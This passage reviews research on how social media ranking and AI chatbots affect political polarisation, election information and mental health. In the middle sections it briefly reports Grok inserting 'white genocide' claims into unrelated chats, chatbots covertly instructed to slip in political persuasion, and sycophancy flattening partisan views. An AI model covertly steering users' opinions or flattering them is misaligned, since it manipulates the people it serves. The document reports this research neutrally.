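Moving someone to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained fewer insults but more politics. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

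The experiment involved 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, all Democrats or Republicans who saw at least some politics in their feeds. A browser extension sent each person's feed to an LLM, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Control groups saw their usual feeds.

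People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the American parties. The margins of error are wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction. The two effects were also oddly similar in size, given that the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group and raised it by only 23% in the other.

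In surveys inside the feed, people were also about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when the extension hid hostile posts, and 5 points angrier when it added them. These changes in anger had faded by the survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience of X, so few of them could have been trying to give the answer the researchers wanted. It is unknown whether the change in warmth lasts, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*.

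A longer experiment suggests that an effect of this kind can continue for as long as the feed stays different. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 election. There were 9,386 participants, including a control group. The five altered rankings variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones or added reliable news. On average they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 s.d. and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. There was no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. (Whether platforms should rank posts this way is a question about safeguards.)

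These effects are small, but so are nearly all effects in this field. An experiment by Ro'ee Levy with 17,635 people found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations on affective polarisation, and a referee for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* cited it as one of the experiments with larger effects.

In an experiment on Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People given the engagement-based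 feed came to think that others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party, but they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube recommended ever more extreme videos to keep people watching. Researchers who then looked for this pattern reached different conclusions. An audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that users could get from ordinary videos to extremist ones by following recommendations. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that recommendations among 800 political channels favoured mainstream and neutral sources. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Muhammad Haroon and colleagues found a filter bubble, mostly for right-leaning users.

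Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people reached extreme YouTube channels mainly through subscriptions and links from other websites, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). Together with the recent audits that found no rabbit holes, this makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations turn many moderate viewers into extremists. The recommendations may still harm a few viewers, and they may have been worse before 2019.

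Research on filter bubbles has also found that users' own choices matter. Eytan Bakshy and colleagues found in 2015 that Facebook's ranking reduced how much people saw of opposing views by 5% to 8%, and they attributed more of the narrowing to the users themselves (summarised in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025)).

The results from X suggest that viewers' choices are hard to separate from the influence of recommendations. Researchers count a visit to an extreme channel through a subscription as the viewer's choice, but the viewer may have discovered the channel through a recommendation months earlier, just as X's users discovered activists in the ranked feed and then followed them. Studies that count only the last click will miss the influence of that earlier recommendation.

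### Which party TikTok favoured

TikTok gives its recommender more control than most platforms do, because the next video starts without the user choosing it. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the recommender using sock-puppet accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. A few skipped the first stage, to represent people with no interest in politics. The 323 accounts with usable results watched about 284,000 recommended videos. Three LLMs classified the transcripts, voting on whether each video was political and which side it took.

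Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.8% more content matching their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking a party rather than praising one. The imbalance appeared in all three states, and differences in likes, views, comments, shares and followers did not explain it. *Nature* published a revised version of the study in 2026, with figures of 11.5% and 7.5%, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*.

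This is good evidence of an imbalance but weak evidence of its cause. Public counts of likes and comments do not show how long people watched, which may strongly affect what a video recommender promotes. If attacks on Democrats held people's attention longer, a recommender could show more of them without being designed to favour either party. Only 23% of the unique videos had transcripts, although their slant did not differ significantly from that of a large sample of the rest. Several of the same researchers had earlier found that YouTube's recommendations in the United States leaned left, so platforms do not all lean the same way.

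### Romania's annulled election

TikTok's best-known political case is Romania's presidential election of November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate few had expected to do well, won the first round, and the Constitutional Court annulled the election in December. Ibrahim and colleagues recount that researchers identified thousands of bot-like accounts working together to amplify Georgescu's campaign on TikTok. Romania's prime minister called for an investigation into the TikTok campaign's funding, and the European Parliament summoned TikTok's chief executive.

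The coordinated accounts are evidence that somebody tried to exploit TikTok's recommender. Fake likes and comments can make a video look popular, and a recommender that promotes popular videos may then show it to real people, so the method does not require any bias on TikTok's part. But the number of fake accounts does not show how many extra voters saw the videos, or how many voted for Georgescu because of them. His supporters may also have had other reasons for voting for him. The annulment was a court's judgment about the election and does not measure TikTok's effect on the result.

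### Why Facebook and X gave different answers

The experiments on Facebook and X disagree less than their headline findings suggest. On both platforms, removing the ranked feed from people who were used to it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Attitudes changed on X only when people were given the ranked feed, which Guess and colleagues did not test on Facebook. If ranked feeds influence people mainly when they first choose whom to follow, the Facebook experiment took place too late to detect that influence.

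The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X's ranked feed were political, compared with about 14% of what Facebook users saw in 2020. The two teams classified posts differently, but such a wide gap is probably real. It matters because a ranking algorithm is unlikely to change political opinions much if the feed contains little political content.

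Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Seven weeks of different posts changed people's views on the investigations into Trump but not their party loyalties. This makes sense because most people have held their party loyalties for years, whereas in the summer of 2023 the investigations were new and many people were still making up their minds. In both experiments, whether people had a ranked or a chronological feed made no difference to affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues did change how people felt about the other party, but they did it by removing nearly all the hostile posts, which no chronological feed does.

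Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their explanation also fits experiments in which people left Facebook, since leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts they follow. They cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced political polarisation. However, much of that reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and people who have left Facebook will see less of that news. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation, so it gives the explanation only limited support.

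None of these experiments lasted longer than about six months, while many people have used ranked feeds for over a decade. Long-term trends give some idea of what they could have missed. Levi Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 American polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Affective polarisation has also not risen consistently in other countries where people use the same platforms. Feeds may have added to polarisation, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

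## How much political influence do chatbots have in ordinary use?

Chatbots mostly answer the questions people bring to them, and few of those are about politics, whereas a feed can show people political posts they weren't looking for. In the experiments on persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss a political issue, and the conversation moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. To get the same effect in an election, a campaign would have to find voters willing to start such a conversation and stay in it. Those voters would have to remember it on polling day, and the other side would have to leave it unanswered.

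### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points, 40% of the effect remains on polling day, and 5% of voters have had the conversation. The average opinion in the whole electorate then moves by

10 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.2 points.

| Change to the example | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| The conversation moves people by 16 points, like the most persuasive ones in the British experiments | 0.32 |
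| Only 15% of the effect remains, as in the ten-month follow-up | 0.075 |
| A fifth of voters have the conversation | 0.8 |
| One voter in 200 has the conversation | 0.02 |
| An equally persuasive chatbot for the other side reaches another 4% of voters | 0.04 |

The number of people reached has by far the widest plausible range, and *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises researchers for concentrating on the effect per person instead. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the net effect depends on what the conversation replaces. If a voter would otherwise have spent the time watching the same party's adverts, the chatbot's net effect is smaller than the experiments suggest.

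These figures don't give the change in vote share, which also depends on how close people start to switching sides. In an electorate of a million, the first example gives 50,000 people a lasting shift of 4 points. If they all move from 30 to 34 out of 100, presumably none of them votes differently. But if a tenth of them start at 48, those 5,000 people end at 52 and may switch sides. That is 0.5% of the electorate, although the average shift is still 0.2 points.

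Velez and colleagues converted changes in opinion into votes for one policy, a basic income of $1,500 a month. They asked people whether they supported it and treated the answers as votes in a referendum, counting undecided people as opponents. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved people by half a point on a five-point scale, which would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued for. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved people by 0.05 points, equivalent to 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

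### How often politics comes up

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to everyday conversations about jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the app's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up immigration, which came up in 0.3% of conversations, or abortion, which came up in 0.04%.

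The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their weak effect. Among people who encountered them, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings got more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert arguments were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

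A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but users might notice. Even with these brief remarks, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less inclined to keep using it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This drew press coverage rather than quietly changing opinion.

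Voters sometimes raise politics with chatbots. In a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). People could give more than one answer. The closest British figure is from a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, in which about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information directly relevant to their choice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. The American figure includes people who only planned to use AI, and chatbots had become more popular by 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third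 in 2024.

Elections account for a tiny share of chatbot use. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections every 20 weeks. These data are compatible with the poll, because a fifth of adults could each ask a question or two about elections and still use chatbots mostly for other things.

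Velez and colleagues think people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. This seems right for people who enjoy arguing about politics, but less so for someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for. That person may well be undecided and has invited the chatbot to influence them.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign can pay to get voters talking about politics with a chatbot instead of waiting for them to bring it up. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale and estimated the cost of winning over each voter.

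In one study, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees raised support for the idea by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher did about as well. The study also measured the cost of getting someone to have a conversation. Dividing the cost of each contact by its lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded person.

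| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The estimate that the chatbot is cheaper depends on assuming that it would keep its whole effect outside a survey, while the video advert would keep only 1% of its effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive on YouTube, where viewers are not paid to concentrate, and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would give the video an effect of 0.7 percentage points and a cost of about $7 per persuaded person, far below the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge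 both assumptions, and say that the chatbot may do worse outside surveys because survey-takers were more willing to engage with it. "Persuaded" here also means that someone told a survey they supported a policy, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

Newer models should lower the chatbot's cost, since three of the same researchers later found that chatbots changed about 50% more minds than a short advert did. Finding enough people to talk to is harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The survey website has about 110,000 American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

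Some voters may also object to the approach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner and trusted the organisation behind it less. They reacted similarly to contact that openly aimed to persuade them. However, the chatbot did not clearly reduce their willingness to take part, the effect that would most directly limit a campaign's reach. They also judged only descriptions, and might react differently to real messages.

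### How accurate are the answers?

More Americans in the AP-NORC poll wanted AI to tell them about candidates than to help them choose one, so factual errors may matter as much as persuasion. The largest test of AI answers about the 2026 midterms covered seven AI services and 63 close races, using common voter questions taken from Google's search suggestions. It had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

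*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the test. The errors in 5.9% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Questions about voting asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

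Across all the questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. The nonprofit published these interim figures before election day.

Other tests found more errors, partly because they set different tasks. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots to list every race and candidate for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual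 error. In an earlier test, reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model's answer included the claim that Californians could vote by text message. Because the tests used different questions and marking standards, these figures do not show how much chatbots have improved.

Chatbots' error rates should also be compared with what voters would have done otherwise. Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters would not spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have advised them to use an internet search, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

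The UK AI Security Institute made such a comparison in randomised trials with 2,858 British participants. Participants researched political issues such as immigration or vaccines using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated true and false statements before and after. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the two groups improved by almost the same amount, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. The trials are good evidence that chatbots can inform people about widely discussed issues. They are weaker evidence for polling dates and local candidates, where a chatbot may find only one out-of-date page.

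### Slant without a campaign

A chatbot's ordinary answers might also lean towards one party, even if nobody has told it to persuade anyone. Researchers have measured this slant in several ways. Some give the model a political questionnaire and make it choose between "agree" and "disagree". Others ask it to write the kinds of text users request, such as letters and essays, on thousands of issues, and record which side each text favours. Others show the answers to voters and ask which way the answers lean.

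These methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model ticks "agree" when a questionnaire proposes higher taxes on the rich, but writes a forceful letter against them when a user asks for one. It would score as left-wing on the questionnaire, while the letter would suggest that it serves both sides. Conservative readers might still notice that its letters for higher taxes are a little warmer. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often gave different answers to a well-known political questionnaire when they could reply freely rather than having to pick an option.

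There is also no agreed political midpoint. If one party's voters are more often wrong about some fact, an accurate answer will seem slanted to them, and a chatbot that gave an answer halfway between the two parties' views would mislead everyone.

In 2024, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily, collecting more than 16 million answers. They found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign (Kulp, 2025). Another MIT project found that answers can also vary from one user to another, but its researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

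A chatbot's slanted answers can influence people who discuss the subject with it. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 of their users to talk to the chatbot about social media. They instructed it to present social media more favourably to some users and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. In an earlier experiment by Jill Fisher and colleagues, people who consulted a model with a liberal or conservative slant moved towards its side, even when that was not their own party's side.

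The researchers deliberately slanted these models, perhaps more strongly than any ordinary product is slanted. But a weaker slant in an ordinary product could reach many more people than a campaign's chatbot, because it would affect everyone who asked about the subject. Competition between companies would not cancel out the slant if their models leaned the same way, and work by Röttger and colleagues suggests that different models' biases are highly correlated.

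### Chatbots and deliberating citizens

People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot may have been misled, or they may have learned something. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to tell these apart by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answer the same policy questions before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. People who disagree about the policies may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

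Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on subjects such as nuclear power, taxes and voting rules from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed a set of the proposals, and a quarter discussed travel instead. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. The researchers checked whether the proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also gained support in the chats.

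On the whole they did. The correlation was statistically significant for the political proposals and for a separate group of proposals about how chatbots should behave. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so it came from discussing the issues. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although users liked some of them much more than others.

However, the chatbots left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged (+0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10), whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone gives neither side a reason to move towards the other.

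The result is mildly encouraging because it makes it less likely that these models were pushing people in directions that informed citizens would reject. But 34 of the 65 proposals were about chatbots themselves, and a similar change in opinion doesn't show similar reasoning. A slanted model could also score well if its slant happened to match the deliberating citizens' conclusions.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

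The clearest benefit comes from conversations designed to correct mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the change lasted at least two months. Across nine trials, such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited by Velez and colleagues.

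This effect is larger than that of the open conversation about basic income, and it concerns beliefs that many people had thought almost immune to argument. But it has the same limits as the findings on political persuasion. The participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas in ordinary life a believer would have to seek out a chatbot that disagreed or keep talking to one after it disagreed.

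### The 2026 elections

CyberScoop reported that campaigns in the American midterms used deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio) of their opponents, which is a different method from persuading voters in conversation. The New York Times reported in July 2026 that politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them. One way is to publish web pages that a chatbot will find and cite. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have a larger effect than the covert instructions they tested. Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often got facts wrong because they relied on inaccurate websites, some of which seemed to be AI-generated.

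Foreign states could use the same route. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Gemini, for example, traced one claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. A researcher told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with a search engine.

These reports describe attempts to influence voters and the answers chatbots gave, but none of them measures how many people changed their vote. An effect the size of the one in the first example, an average shift of 0.2 points, would be very hard to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 245,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An ordinary election survey of a few thousand people would miss a shift that small, even if the shift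 were large enough to decide a close race.

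## Do recommender feeds damage mental health?

Effects too small for an ordinary survey to detect can matter for mental health as well as for elections. A 14-year-old girl who spends two hours every evening on Instagram might become unhappy about her body for several reasons. The time itself may harm her, because she would otherwise be asleep or out with friends. The ranking may harm her, if the software keeps showing her pictures of thin women because she lingers over them. Or a few videos about starving oneself may have hurt her because she was already at risk, while her classmates scrolled past them. Deleting the app would remove all three causes, but a chronological feed would change only the ranking, and stricter moderation would remove only the videos.

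People often treat these explanations as one in public debate. The best experiments are on social media use as a whole, and there is much less evidence about the effects of ranking.

### Facebook comes to college

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this schedule as a natural experiment. They matched the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. Their basic comparison was

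effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it).

If distress rose by 0.10 s.d. at the first group of colleges and by 0.02 s.d. at the second, the estimate would be 0.08 s.d. The subtraction removes permanent differences between colleges and events that affected all students alike. It does not remove a change that hit the early colleges just as Facebook arrived, which is a concern because more selective colleges generally got Facebook first. The researchers therefore allowed for a different steady trend in each group of colleges, and also compared students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

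Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, or with about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with time on the platform, at least over the two and a half years the data covered. More students also said poor mental health had hurt their academic work.

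Students most likely felt worse because they compared themselves with their peers. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus, had less money or weren't in a fraternity or sorority, and so had more reason to feel left out. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

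A ranking algorithm cannot have caused any of this harm. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, Facebook at the time had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. The study is good evidence that joining a social network made some students unhappier, but its estimate may not apply to a service like TikTok, where most videos come from strangers.

### Paying people to leave

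In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and two other economists paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 election. It involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off for one week. Everyone therefore knew the study involved quitting, and the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

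Among people who stayed away, leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 s.d., and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 s.d. Some people came back early, so the intention-to-treat effects are slightly smaller, at about 0.052 and 0.037 s.d. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes tested across the project.

The average improvement was equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A meta-analysis cited by Allcott and colleagues found that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook therefore had about 22% of the effect of a typical treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

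Software on some participants' phones recorded how they used the time they saved. Those who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, using other apps, while those who left Facebook cut their total use by only nine minutes a day. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook or Instagram with using apps such as TikTok and YouTube. If those apps do similar harm, giving up all of these platforms might have a larger effect.

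Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and those who agree to quit for $25 a week may differ from those who refuse. The election could also have made the platforms more stressful than usual, although politically active people did not benefit significantly more from leaving. Meta's staff helped run the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

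### The argument about teenagers

According to Braghieri and colleagues, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in young people's mental health, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that most of the evidence is correlational and that young people who are already struggling may turn to social media more.

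Official bodies have disagreed too. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned of social media's risks to young people in an advisory that cited the college study. Later that year, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

Time on social media has a fairly consistent but small correlation with symptoms of anxiety and depression. In 2024 Luisa Fassi, Amy Orben and colleagues pooled 143 studies of about 1.1 million adolescents. In clinical samples the correlation was 0.08, so time on social media and symptoms share less than 1% of their variation. The correlations in the general population were similar. In an earlier review, Betul Keles and colleagues also found a general link, though not in every study, and suggested that habits such as comparing oneself with others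 may matter more than time spent.

The causal effect behind a small correlation could be larger than the correlation suggests, or zero. When Allcott and colleagues applied the standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so one cannot assume that correlations exaggerate the harm.

Pooling the experiments has not settled the matter either. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the collection mixed breaks from social media of a day or so with breaks of several weeks. People who give up a habit may feel worse at first, so experiments with short breaks could miss a benefit that appears later. The objection is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results, and sorting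 studies by length afterwards lets people choose the cutoff that suits their argument.

The harm may also be collective. A girl who quits Instagram alone may gain little or even end up worse off, because her friends still arrange everything there. If her whole class quit, they might all see more of each other. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to quit cannot measure that benefit. The college study could capture collective effects because Facebook reached whole campuses, and its estimate is larger than either estimate from the 2020 experiment. But the students answered different questions and used a different product, so the difference is only weak evidence that the harm is collective.

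Social media probably does a small amount of harm, on average, to students and adults. The evidence does not establish that it is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health, and the largest experiments included nobody under 18. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the benefit to people aged 18 to 24 of leaving Instagram for five weeks was about 17% as large as the rise in their age group's distress between 2008 and 2022. They add that this is not an estimate of how much of the rise Instagram caused, because five weeks without an app is very different from a whole country adopting it over 15 years.

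### What ranking adds

People who quit a platform lose contact with friends, photographs and arguments as well as the ranking, so quitting can't show what the ranking alone does to mental health. To find that out, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change what they see.

In January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users without asking them. For a week, it randomly withheld some of the positive posts, or some of the negative ones, from their feeds. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The researchers called this emotional contagion, but the users may only have been matching the tone around them.

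In later experiments, Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt. Both teams found that ranking affected readers' anger, but the changes that Piccardi and colleagues produced on X had faded by the survey after the experiment.

Ranking therefore affects adults' feelings in the moment. This does not establish that it affects their mental health, because depression lasts for weeks or months, while annoyance at a post may pass within hours. However, a feed could also lower someone's mood slightly every day for years, and a week-long experiment would miss most of that harm. Long experiments that assign teenagers to different feeds and measure depression would be far more informative, and the companies that run the feeds are best placed to conduct them.

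### Accounts that pretend to be thirteen

Much of the public alarm about ranking comes from audits in which researchers pose as children. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts for invented 13-year-olds in four countries. The researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. TikTok recommended content about suicide within 2.6 minutes and content about eating disorders within 8 minutes. Accounts whose usernames suggested a worry about weight got more harmful videos than the others.

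Amnesty International published a similar investigation of TikTok in 2023, which *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) describes as evidence of a "rabbit hole". Amnesty's accounts also represented 13-year-olds, and some showed an interest in mental health. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos TikTok showed to the accounts with this interest were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as it showed to the accounts without it.

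The audits are good evidence that TikTok's recommender could quickly deliver such material to a new account that showed an interest in it. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens to children. TikTok replied to the 2022 report that the accounts did not behave like real people. This is partly right, since a real girl who pauses on a sad video will probably also pause on videos about other things, such as football or dancing, and each of those pauses is a signal to recommend something else. But a girl in crisis might behave much like the test accounts.

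The labels are also broad, so a video labelled as being about eating disorders may encourage starvation, or it may describe recovery and persuade the viewer to see a doctor. An audit cannot show that a video made anyone's mental health worse. To find that out, researchers would have to follow real viewers, and they could not ethically assign children to watch videos that promote self-harm.

The most famous case of such exposure is that of Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life in 2017, aged 14. In the last six months of her life, she saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts related to depression, self-harm or suicide. A coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. The coroner had detailed evidence about her case, but did not have to decide how many other viewers such posts harm.

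### Who is harmed

In the college study, the effects were largest among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits predicted a high risk of mental illness. In that group, Facebook's arrival also increased depression diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use. This matters because the other results are based mostly on how people said they felt.

In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most, by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving Facebook, however, helped people over 35 more than younger people. The researchers had not specified these groups in advance, although they chose to look at young women because of existing public concern. People who felt worse at the start did not benefit significantly more from leaving either platform.

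Averages can also hide people who benefit. Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week. About 46% felt better after browsing social media, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. The sample was small, and mood may have affected browsing as well as browsing affecting mood, but studies that measure only average effects could not have detected these differences.

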